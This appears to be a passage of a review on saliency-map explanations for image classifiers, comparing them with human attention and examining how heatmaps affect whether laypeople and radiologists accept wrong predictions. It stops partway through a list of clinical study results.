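A blank area on a gaze map means nobody looked there, but a standard convolutional network processes the whole image, including the areas that Grad-CAM leaves blank.

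### The same regions shown to people and to a network

Overlap doesn't show whose regions are better for recognising the image. Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) by giving people and a network the same task. They reused the 60 photographs and blacked out everything except the 5% chosen as most important by gaze-pointing, drawing, Grad-CAM or XRAI. XRAI divides the photograph into segments and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients scores.

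In each trial, people read a category name, saw a masked photograph and said whether the two matched. In the first experiment, with 24 people, a wrong name could come from any other category, so people could often rule it out by colour alone. In the second, with 24 new people, a wrong name always came from the most similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers then gave the masked photographs to the ResNet-152 that the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps were meant to explain. The table shows people's errors in the second experiment and how often the network ranked the right class among its top five.

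| Region chosen by | People's errors: objects | Indoor | Landscapes | Network's top-five hits: objects | Indoor | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 0% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

For images of objects, XRAI's regions were easier than Grad-CAM's for both people and the network to classify. Müller and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's regions were easier for both to classify in landscapes, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage for the network covers only 20 photographs, so Grad-CAM's advantage for the network rests on three landscapes. Its advantage for people was clear in the first experiment but not in the second.

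Human participants did about equally well with regions that people had chosen by gaze and by drawing, while the network recognised more than twice as many objects from the drawings as from gaze. It even did better with the drawings than with regions from its own saliency maps. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the network did worse with the gaze regions because they consisted of scattered blobs with hard edges, which people could ignore.

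People had an easier task than the network, because they only had to accept or reject one label while it chose among 365 classes. With only 5% of the picture visible, the network never ranked the right indoor scene among its top five. With more than 30% visible, it succeeded on about 90% of indoor scenes when shown XRAI's regions, more than with any other kind. People had found XRAI's small regions of indoor scenes the hardest, but they never saw the larger ones.

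In a third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each region depicted its category, and their ratings largely followed performance. On a ten-point scale, drawings scored 9.7 and Grad-CAM's regions 6.7 for objects, while Grad-CAM's regions scored 7.2 and XRAI's 4.5 for indoor scenes. Kares and colleagues found no such link between ratings and performance. The tasks may explain the difference, because here both ratings and performance depended on how recognisable the region was, and neither required people to understand the network.

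Two older studies seem to disagree about whether people or networks choose more useful image regions, but differences in their measures and images explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people recognised scenes from fewer pieces when a network had ranked the pieces than when other people had. The people ranking the pieces put the object first and left out surroundings that others needed. Rong and colleagues (2021) found that a network could classify birds from a smaller area when human gaze had selected it. Their participants had to tell apart two similar species and looked at the detail that distinguished them.

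### When human maps beat a model's own saliency maps

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues treated human attention maps as if they were explanations of a model and measured faithfulness by deletion and insertion.

For image classification, Liu and colleagues used eye movements from an earlier study in which people either named the object as quickly as possible or wrote an explanation of its label. The maps made from eye movements in both tasks were less faithful than Grad-CAM to the two classifiers tested, ResNet-50 and Xception, but those from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the naming task. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to people looking at just enough to name an object, but at as much relevant detail as possible to explain its label.

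The result was different for object detection, in which a model must find and locate every object in an image. The researchers tested two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, on street scenes, and tracked people's eyes as they searched the same scenes for vehicles. The maps of where people looked were usually more faithful than the saliency maps on the insertion test, although the participants knew nothing about the detectors. The deletion test gave the same result for YOLOv5s but not for Faster R-CNN.

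Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors use similar features and that the saliency methods capture these features badly. The claim about the saliency methods is well supported. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole picture, which discards information about which location matters for which car, and its maps of the detectors contained many marks away from any vehicle. The claim that people and detectors use similar features is less certain. The insertion test revealed at most as much of the picture as the detected objects covered, so any smooth map centred on the vehicles would probably have done well.

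The researchers then built a method, HAG-XAI, that adjusts the saliency map until it resembles human attention:

$$S = G_2 * \sum_m \mu\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(G_1 * \varphi_1\big(\tfrac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k}\big)\big) \odot \varphi_2(A^k)\Big)\Big)$$

As in Grad-CAM, $A^k$ is a feature map, and $y^m$ is the score of the $m$-th detected object. Here $\odot$ means that gradients and feature maps are multiplied cell by cell, which keeps the location information that Grad-CAM loses by averaging. The functions $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ rescale positive and negative values separately, $G_1$ and $G_2$ blur the result, and $\mu$ stops large objects from dominating the map. Training sets only eight numbers in this formula.

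For classification, the adjusted maps resembled human attention more but were slightly less faithful in most cases. For detection, they improved on both counts, except on Faster R-CNN's deletion score. The researchers also switched off parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Parts switched on | YOLOv5s: insertion score | YOLOv5s: similarity to human map | Faster R-CNN: insertion score | Faster R-CNN: similarity to human map |
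|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.54 |
| Blurring only | 0.081 | 0.67 | 0.132 | 0.64 |
| All | 0.084 | 0.69 | 0.129 | 0.72 |

Blurring alone produced nearly all the gain in faithfulness. The method fitted the amount of blur to human attention, but a developer might have found a suitable amount without any human data. Across individual images, the link between human-likeness and faithfulness was also weak. The insertion score had a correlation of 0.18 with similarity to the human map for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, and the deletion score had no significant correlation for either model.

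### The same place, a different feature

Even if a model and a person rely on the same region, such as a husky's head, one may use the outline of the ears and the other the texture of the fur. A faithful saliency map can reveal that they use different regions, but not that they use different features of the same region. This may be why maps did not help people with the fox images in Colin and colleagues' study.

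Grad-CAM loses information about individual features when it adds up the feature maps. Before the last step, the value of a cell is $\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}$. For example, one network might have a fur feature with the value 2 at the ear and a weight of 0.5, while another has an ear-outline feature with the value 4 and a weight of 0.25. Both contribute 1.0, so both maps show the same red ear. For ResNet-152, Grad-CAM adds up 2,048 feature maps, and the sum doesn't show which of them made the cell bright. Other saliency methods also end with one score per location, so they have the same limit. Prototype models, which justify a label by pointing to similar parts of training images, have a related problem, since people's judgements of which parts were similar often differed from the models' in the HIVE experiments.

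Researchers have to change an image to find out what a model uses in it. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues did this with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. People mostly identified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

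Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture often filled the background as well as the object, so the networks received more evidence for it. The texture also carried colours and pieces of outline from its own class. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

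Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter, removed colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling nine pieces mainly disrupts the overall shape, while shuffling 36 also breaks up local shapes such as an ear. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 category names.

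An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter reduced the texture in images. It kept 83% when images were cut into nine shuffled pieces, but only 28% with 36 pieces, where people kept 76%. The network evidently depended on local shapes much more than people did. The texture result is less conclusive because the filter left about half of the texture in place, by the researchers' measure, and a network that relied heavily on texture might still have performed well with that half.

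Some newer models came closer to people, but others did not improve. A ResNet-50 trained with modern techniques kept 62% of its accuracy with 36 pieces, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. The models closest to people overall were trained on pictures paired with text. The cue that models rely on most also depends on the field. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied most on colour, and that models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than models for everyday photographs did.

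### Training models to use human regions

More accurate models do not necessarily rely on image regions closer to those people use. Fel, Felipe and colleagues compared 84 networks with people in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022). Their human maps came from two clicking games, Clicktionary with 200 images and ClickMe with 196,499. The partner who names the object is a person in Clicktionary but a network in ClickMe, so ClickMe players may have learned to reveal parts that this network recognises.

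The researchers computed the rank correlation between each network's gradient map and the ClickMe map of the same image, then divided it by the agreement between two halves of the players. The best network reached only 38% of human agreement. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached 22%. Only half of the networks matched people better than the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is the same for every image. People concentrated on animals' faces and on the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks used more of the surroundings.

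Plain gradient maps are noisy, and the noise may have lowered these scores. Fel and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the networks' saliency maps. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had found most important, and gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture showed an animal. The networks did the same task. Fel and colleagues then compared how people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the picture appeared, and again the more accurate networks tended to be less like people.

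This result and the 2025 finding that modern networks are more like people can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. A network can become less dependent on local shapes while using more of the background. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still reports the trade-off between accuracy and human-like strategies.

To reverse this trend, Fel and colleagues developed the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty to a network's training whenever its gradient map differs from the human one. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, training minimises

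$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures classification errors, $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ shrinks both maps to several sizes, so they have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ puts them on a common scale, and the plus sign keeps only values above the average.

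A vision transformer trained this way went from 28.7% to 72.6% of human agreement and became four percentage points more accurate. The higher agreement is partly to be expected, because the training rewarded exactly what the researchers then measured. The animal test is better evidence, because the harmonized transformer also became more like people there, although it was not trained for that.

### Should maps look more human?

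Müller and colleagues argued in 2023 that similarity to human attention is a relevant measure of a map's quality. They cited a finding by Nourani and colleagues that people underrate a model whose explanations make no sense to them. If so, a more human-like map could prevent unjustified distrust of an accurate model. Liu and colleagues add that people look at features that distinguish one object from another, so their attention can guide a saliency method that has trouble finding such features. The results for object detection show that this guidance can also make a map more faithful.

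The opposing view is that a human-like map hides how the model differs from people, which is what viewers need to know. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a map adjusted to human attention will shift towards the dog. Viewers already tend to assume that the model sees as they do, and such a map would reinforce that assumption. Müller and colleagues (2024) warn against favouring methods that make sense to people but misrepresent the network. Human maps are also a questionable standard, since Zhang's participants left out surroundings that other people needed.

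The objection is convincing for image classification, where HAG-XAI's maps became more human-like and mostly less faithful. It is weaker for detection, because the original maps were poor. But Liu and colleagues measured plausibility as similarity to human gaze and never showed the maps to viewers, so we don't know whether the maps would help anyone understand the detectors better.

Training the model itself avoids part of the problem, because the model changes along with its map. If a harmonized classifier relies on the dog's face, its map can be both human-like and faithful. But the classifier may still use the texture of the fur where a person uses the shape of the muzzle, and a viewer who sees the face highlighted has even less reason to suspect a difference.

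## Do saliency maps make people accept wrong predictions?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found that people who saw explanations of a classifier's predictions accepted about 60% of the wrong ones. It tested four kinds of explanation on 950 crowd workers, 50 in each of 19 studies. Two of the four are saliency maps, from Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a classifier that scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the evidence it actually used. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match regions of the image to prototypes, which are small patches of training images. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one is present.

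The photographs came from ImageNet and from a collection covering 200 bird species. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted and true classes so that people would rely on the explanation and not on what they knew about birds. Before starting, each participant saw one example explanation for a right prediction and one for a wrong prediction.

In the agreement task, people rated how confident they were that each prediction was correct.

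| Explanation | Photographs | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

When people saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for bird images, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. They did no better with BagNet's heatmaps on ImageNet, although those heatmaps are faithful to the model by design.

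### Choosing between four maps

In the distinction task, people saw explanations for four candidate classes and tried to pick the correct one. With the two heatmap methods, they also picked the class they thought the model had predicted. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on either question.

| Explanation | Photographs | Correct class picked, model right | Correct class picked, model wrong | Model's class picked, model right | Model's class picked, model wrong |
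|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | Birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

People could score 71.2% with Grad-CAM without being able to tell whether the model was right. When the model is right, the map for its choice is also the map for the correct species, so anyone who picks the most convincing of the four maps will score well. When the model was wrong, people still identified its choice more than half the time, but they identified the correct species no more often than by guessing. They evidently learned something from Grad-CAM's maps about which species the model favoured, but almost nothing about whether it was right.

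BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the most red in total. To identify its prediction, people only needed to pick the reddest of four heatmaps, but they managed this for just half of the bird photographs that the model classified correctly. The heatmaps of its leading classes must look similar to people. For the prototype models, Kim and colleagues report results of the distinction task only for correct predictions. People picked the right species in 54.5% of these cases with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

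ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, so Kim and colleagues repeated those studies with the true class name showing. When the model was right, correct choices fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. They suggest that the name leads people to favour maps that cover the named object. With 50 people in each study, drops this small could easily be due to chance.

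In the agreement task, too, people's confidence in a prediction was almost uncorrelated with three localisation metrics, which measure how well the heatmap covers the object. This counts against the idea that people accept a prediction because the heatmap sits on the object.

For the prototype models, people rated how similar each prototype was to the region that the model had matched with it. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's own similarity scores and no significant relation to ProtoPNet's. An explanation of the form "this wing looks like that wing" can't persuade viewers for the right reasons if they don't see the likeness. Participants did understand decision trees themselves, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly.

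Participants also valued explanations. To choose a model without them, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with explanations for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Poor judgement or a habit of accepting

A viewer may accept 67% of wrong predictions because she cannot tell them from right ones, or because she tends to accept whatever she sees. Psychologists separate these two causes with signal detection theory, which assumes that each prediction gives her an impression of how likely it is to be right. These impressions follow one bell curve for right predictions and another for wrong ones, with the curve for right predictions centered on a somewhat higher value. She accepts a prediction if her impression exceeds a threshold.

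Let $H$ be the share of right predictions she accepts and $F$ the share of wrong ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Her sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two curves, and her response bias $c$ is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

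A $d'$ of 0 means that she can't tell right from wrong predictions, and a negative $c$ means that she leans towards accepting. For Grad-CAM on birds, the two rates give

$$d' = z(0.724) - z(0.672) = 0.595 - 0.446 \approx 0.15$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.595 + 0.446) \approx -0.52$$

An unbiased viewer with this sensitivity would judge 53% of predictions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This bias alone would lead a viewer with no sensitivity to accept about 70% of predictions, whether correct or wrong. Across the other five rows of the agreement results, $d'$ ranges from 0.04 for BagNet on ImageNet to 0.53 for ProtoPNet, and $c$ is always negative.

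These values are only illustrative, because they come from averages over 50 people. Suppose one person accepts 98% of right predictions and 84% of wrong ones, and another accepts 16% and 2%. Each has a $d'$ of about 1.06, but their average rates, 57% and 43%, give a $d'$ of only 0.35. Participants in the Grad-CAM study varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points, so the $d'$ of 0.15 may understate how well individuals told right predictions from wrong ones. A proper analysis would estimate both quantities for each person.

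Leaning towards acceptance is not always a mistake. If a viewer expects the model to be right 70% of the time and can't tell which predictions are wrong, she can expect to judge 70% of them correctly by accepting them all, but only 58% by accepting a random 70%. She lacks sensitivity, and a warning to be more sceptical would not improve it.

### Was it confirmation bias?

Kim and colleagues call their result confirmation bias. That term usually implies a prior belief, but few of their participants can have had one about the species, since they probably couldn't name the bird and the predicted name was hidden. They may have assumed that the model was right and interpreted the map accordingly, but the study did not measure whether they held that assumption.

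Deference to the model would produce the same numbers, and in that case automation bias would be the better name for the effect. A habit of agreeing would produce them too. People tend to say yes to questionnaire statements regardless of content, and a participant who didn't recognize the bird may have done so here.

The study also cannot show that the maps caused the agreement, because every participant saw an explanation. Kim and colleagues left out a condition without explanations, arguing that it would contain no relevant information with the class names hidden. They compared their results with chance instead, but people without relevant information do not necessarily accept half of the predictions they see. If people had also accepted 67% of the wrong predictions when shown only the bird and told that the model had identified it, the maps would not have increased acceptance.

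To separate the biases, an experimenter can record each person's own answer first. With two possible labels, each trial then falls into one of four cells:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer agrees with the model's | Both are right | Both make the same mistake |
| Own answer disagrees with the model's | Only the model is right | Only the person is right |

Some participants would see the prediction with a map and others the prediction alone. If the map strengthens confirmation bias, it should raise acceptance in the top row and lower it in the bottom row, because people would read the map as support for what they already thought. If it strengthens automation bias, it should raise acceptance in the bottom row, including the cell where the person abandons a right answer. The direction of the map's effect in the bottom row therefore distinguishes the two biases. To detect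 a habit of saying yes, the experimenter can ask half the participants whether the prediction is wrong instead of whether it is right. People with the habit would then reject more predictions.

Participants in such an experiment need to form their own opinions about the photographs, so unfamiliar birds with hidden names are unsuitable. The experimenter can't control who disagrees with the model, but can choose photographs on which earlier participants were split. With more than two labels, there is a fifth kind of trial, in which the person and the model give different wrong labels.

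HIVE's 67.2% pools all wrong predictions, whatever the person would have said alone.

### A comparison with no map

A baseline does exist in an experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, with 320 laypeople. Participants saw a photograph, the label that ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence score, and said whether the label was correct. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following:

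- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that keeps the class score highest
- an object map, which marks whatever stands out in the photograph and takes no account of the classifier
- the three nearest neighbours, meaning the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most like the one in question

Half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, and half judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, a collection covering 120 breeds. Everyone saw the predicted label, and before each question they saw a short definition of it with three sample pictures. They practised on five photographs with feedback and then judged 40 without it. Ten of the 40 were clear cases that the researchers used to screen out inattentive participants, and the results come from the other 30.

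The researchers balanced the natural photographs so that the network was right on half of them. A third were hard by design, since the network was right with a confidence below 30% or wrong with a confidence of at least 80%. In those cases, the score itself pointed people the wrong way. The acceptance rates for natural photographs follow from the accuracies in the paper's appendix:

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong accepted | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong accepted |
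|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Object map | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

Without any map, people accepted 39% of wrong labels on ImageNet and 58% on the dog images. With Grad-CAM, these rates were 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points higher. Each rate is based on roughly 300 answers from about 30 people, so differences of a few points could be chance, and a moderate effect could have been missed. Still, most of the wrong agreement in the Grad-CAM groups would evidently have happened without the maps. HIVE's 67.2% may likewise overstate the maps' effect.

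The results on dog photographs are better evidence that an explanation can mislead. Extremal Perturbation and nearest neighbours each raised how often people accepted wrong predictions by about nine points. Across all dog photographs, people shown either explanation judged significantly less accurately than people shown only the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the maps often marked a dog's whole face, which looks like a good reason for naming a breed but does not distinguish it from similar breeds.

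The object map, also a coloured overlay on a dog, had the opposite effect. It made people reject more dog labels, both right and wrong, so the presence of a heatmap is not enough to persuade people. The map tended to mark the whole body or something irrelevant, and the researchers suspect that people had expected a more specific reason.

Nguyen and colleagues also included adversarial images, photographs altered so slightly that people hardly notice but the network gives a wrong label. Counting these, two thirds of all the labels that participants saw were wrong. The overall shares of correct judgements were as follows:

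| | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| With Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| With three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On adversarial dogs, the confidence score alone worked best, and people who saw any explanation tended to agree with the wrong label more often.

The results look different for ordinary photographs, where the network is mostly right. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to estimate accuracy on such photographs. A simple rule that accepts every ImageNet label above a certain confidence would be right 80.8% of the time, people with the confidence score 84.8%, and people with the best heatmaps 88.8%. The heatmap's gain comes largely from easy photographs that the network labelled correctly, which are very common in practice but made up only a sixth of the balanced set. People accepted 98% of these labels with Grad-CAM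 and 92% without it. This is a real benefit if it holds up, but it is based on only about 100 answers in each group. An explanation that makes people more likely to agree with the model can also look helpful as long as the model is usually right.

On dogs, people did worse than the simple rule, which scored 81.1%, whether they saw the confidence score alone or any kind of heatmap. With nearest neighbours they did slightly better than the rule, at 82.9%, even though their score on the balanced photographs was among the lowest.

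Participants saw the label before giving their own answer, so this experiment can't separate confirmation bias from deference either. They did say before each trial whether they knew the class. On ImageNet, they were half a point to six points more accurate on classes they knew, depending on the explanation. On dogs, knowing the breed made almost no difference.

Here too, localisation metrics predicted people's accuracy poorly. Three metrics had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with accuracy for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and correlations close to zero for the other combinations of map and dataset.

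### Examples in place of maps

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours were the only explanation that clearly improved people's judgement. The network labelled one photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet". The neighbours were real lorikeets, which had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see that the label was wrong. A Grad-CAM map of the same photograph highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label.

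Eleven machine-learning researchers did the same task. The six who used nearest neighbours judged 76.7% of ImageNet labels correctly, and the five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% correctly. The groups are tiny, but laypeople also did better with nearest neighbours, and knowing how Grad-CAM works did not seem to help the researchers much.

The same explanation failed on dogs because it showed examples only from the predicted class. When the network mistakes an Eskimo dog for a malamute, the explanation shows three malamutes that look very much like the dog in the photograph, and to a layperson they seem to prove the label right. Participants saw no pictures of Eskimo dogs, which would have looked just as convincing.

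Taesiri, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022), from the same group, tried to fix this in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. They built classifiers that match small patches of the photograph to patches of training images and show people the matching pairs. A viewer can then compare two beaks instead of two whole birds. In a study on ImageNet and bird images, these explanations helped people reject wrong predictions more accurately than the other methods tested, including plain nearest neighbours. People and the classifier together were also more accurate than either alone.

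*PCNN* (2024), a later paper led by Giang Nguyen, addressed the one-sided evidence by showing people nearest neighbours from several of the most probable classes. They accepted fewer wrong predictions than when they saw examples from only the top class. Another 2024 paper from the group let 18 experts change which patches the classifier compared and see how its answer changed. Across 1,400 decisions about birds, the experts were not significantly more accurate with this control than with fixed explanations.

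### Does a faithful explanation help people catch errors?

Tomczyk and colleagues used HIVE's protocol in a 2026 pilot study of their own classifier. The classifier computes the evidence for each part of a bird from that part alone, so its explanations are faithful by construction. They compared it with Grad-CAM and two other part-based classifiers, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. The 33 participants had to pick the correct species from four candidates and predict the model's choice.

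| Explanation | Correct species picked, all trials | Correct species picked, model right | Model's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Tomczyk and colleagues' classifier | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The new classifier ranked first in every column, but the only significant difference the researchers report is with PDiscoFormer. Its advantage seems to come from the trials where the model was right. If those made up about half of the trials, as the percentages suggest, people picked the correct species in roughly 30% of the remaining trials with the new classifier and 32% with Grad-CAM, both near the 25% expected from guessing. With the new classifier, people were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, by a wider margin than with the other methods, so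 they had some sense of when they were right. The researchers report no agreement task, so the study doesn't directly measure how often people accept a wrong prediction.

### When people can check the answer

People accept errors less readily in some experiments. In the Bayesian Teaching experiments, maps made people more suspicious of the classifier. The lowest rate of agreement with wrong predictions comes from *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026). The model in this study answers questions about a scanned page, such as "What is the name of the University?". It produces a heatmap of the regions relevant to the question, draws a red rectangle around the predicted location of the answer, and then reads the answer only from inside that rectangle.

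Seventeen people judged six of its answers, four right and two wrong. They judged 88% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones to be correct. The same calculation as for HIVE gives a sensitivity of about 2.5 and almost no bias. In a second part, they saw six other pages without the model's answer and tried to work out the answer from the explanations. They succeeded in 88% of the cases where the model had been right and 15% of those where it had been wrong.

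The 9% is three acceptances out of 34, all involving the same two documents. Other mistakes might have been harder to spot. No group worked without explanations, so the rectangle may have helped participants less than reading the page did.

Indrehus and colleagues also conclude that the explanations support checking without inducing blind trust. They base this partly on participants' agreement, at 5.76 on a seven-point scale, that they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. But this rating measures what participants intended to do, and they had just spent up to half an hour checking answers. The low rate of wrong agreement is better evidence, though it comes from only two documents.

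The task probably explains most of the contrast with the birds. People can see at a glance whether a printed sum with a rectangle around it answers the question. A red blob on a warbler doesn't help them check the prediction unless they know what the species' wing bars should look like. ImageNet lies in between, since most people know what a lorikeet or a grocery store looks like. Consistent with this, people in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong predictions less often on ImageNet than on dogs. Clinicians have the knowledge to check a highlighted spot on a scan, though what they find is seldom as clear as print.

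## Do highlighted regions lead clinicians to follow wrong advice?

Wrong advice strongly affects radiologists too, even though they know what a tumour or a fracture looks like and should be harder to mislead than the laypeople who accepted about 60% of wrong predictions in HIVE. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade that guides the next step in a patient's care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

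| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't estimate what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers simulated the AI, which erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The mammogram study also doesn't report how the radiologists graded the 12 mammograms without AI, so they might have graded some wrongly even without its advice.

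The experiment also does not show automation bias in the absence of a map. The researchers varied the suggested category, but the interface also displayed its result as a heatmap that could be switched off, according to a figure caption in the Radiological Society of North America's announcement, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

### The same advice with and without a map

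A 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan compared AI advice with and without heatmaps, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography exams three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision in half of these cases and afterwards in the other half.

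| What the radiologists did with altered advice | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it came first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct reading to match it when it came second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Errors of both kinds were therefore about half as common with heatmaps. When the researchers left the advice unaltered, accuracy was 90.1% with advice and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided. This is the most favourable result for saliency maps among the clinical studies described here, and it contradicts the worry that a heatmap makes wrong advice more persuasive.

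The order of the rounds is a serious weakness, however, because the heatmaps always came last. By then the radiologists were reading the same examinations for the third time and had already encountered the AI's mistakes, so they may have become more sceptical even without the maps. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the advice came first, the raw counts imply that heatmaps cut the odds of following it to about 0.38 of their former level, but the researchers' adjusted analysis gives 0.56.

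How the researchers produced the errors may matter even more. They altered the recommendation, and if the heatmap still came from the model's original output, it contained evidence against the altered advice. For example, a strong red spot over a suspicious mass would appear beside a recommendation lowered by one category. When a model makes a genuine mistake, the same faulty computation produces both the map and the recommendation, so the map is less likely to reveal the mistake.

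Other studies found smaller benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Without the group that got the prediction alone, the whole six-point gain would have looked like a benefit of AI with explanations.

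In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen each scan once, so the second look may account for part of the gain. The study also provides little evidence on whether clinicians follow wrong advice, because the maps missed a lesion or marked it too faintly in only three to five images.

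### How few studies test for harm

Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept errors, and only two of these six safety studies reported an improvement. By comparison, 76% of the studies that measured understanding found that explanations improved it, and 73% of those that measured trust found that explanations increased it.

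Both of the favourable studies used displays designed to prevent overreliance. One deliberately made it harder to accept the advice at once, and the other presented contrasting explanations, much as a court hears two sides. The remaining four produced these results:

- In a study of SHAP and decision-tree explanations, clinicians went along with 86% of cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified.
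- In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and had no significant effect on trust.
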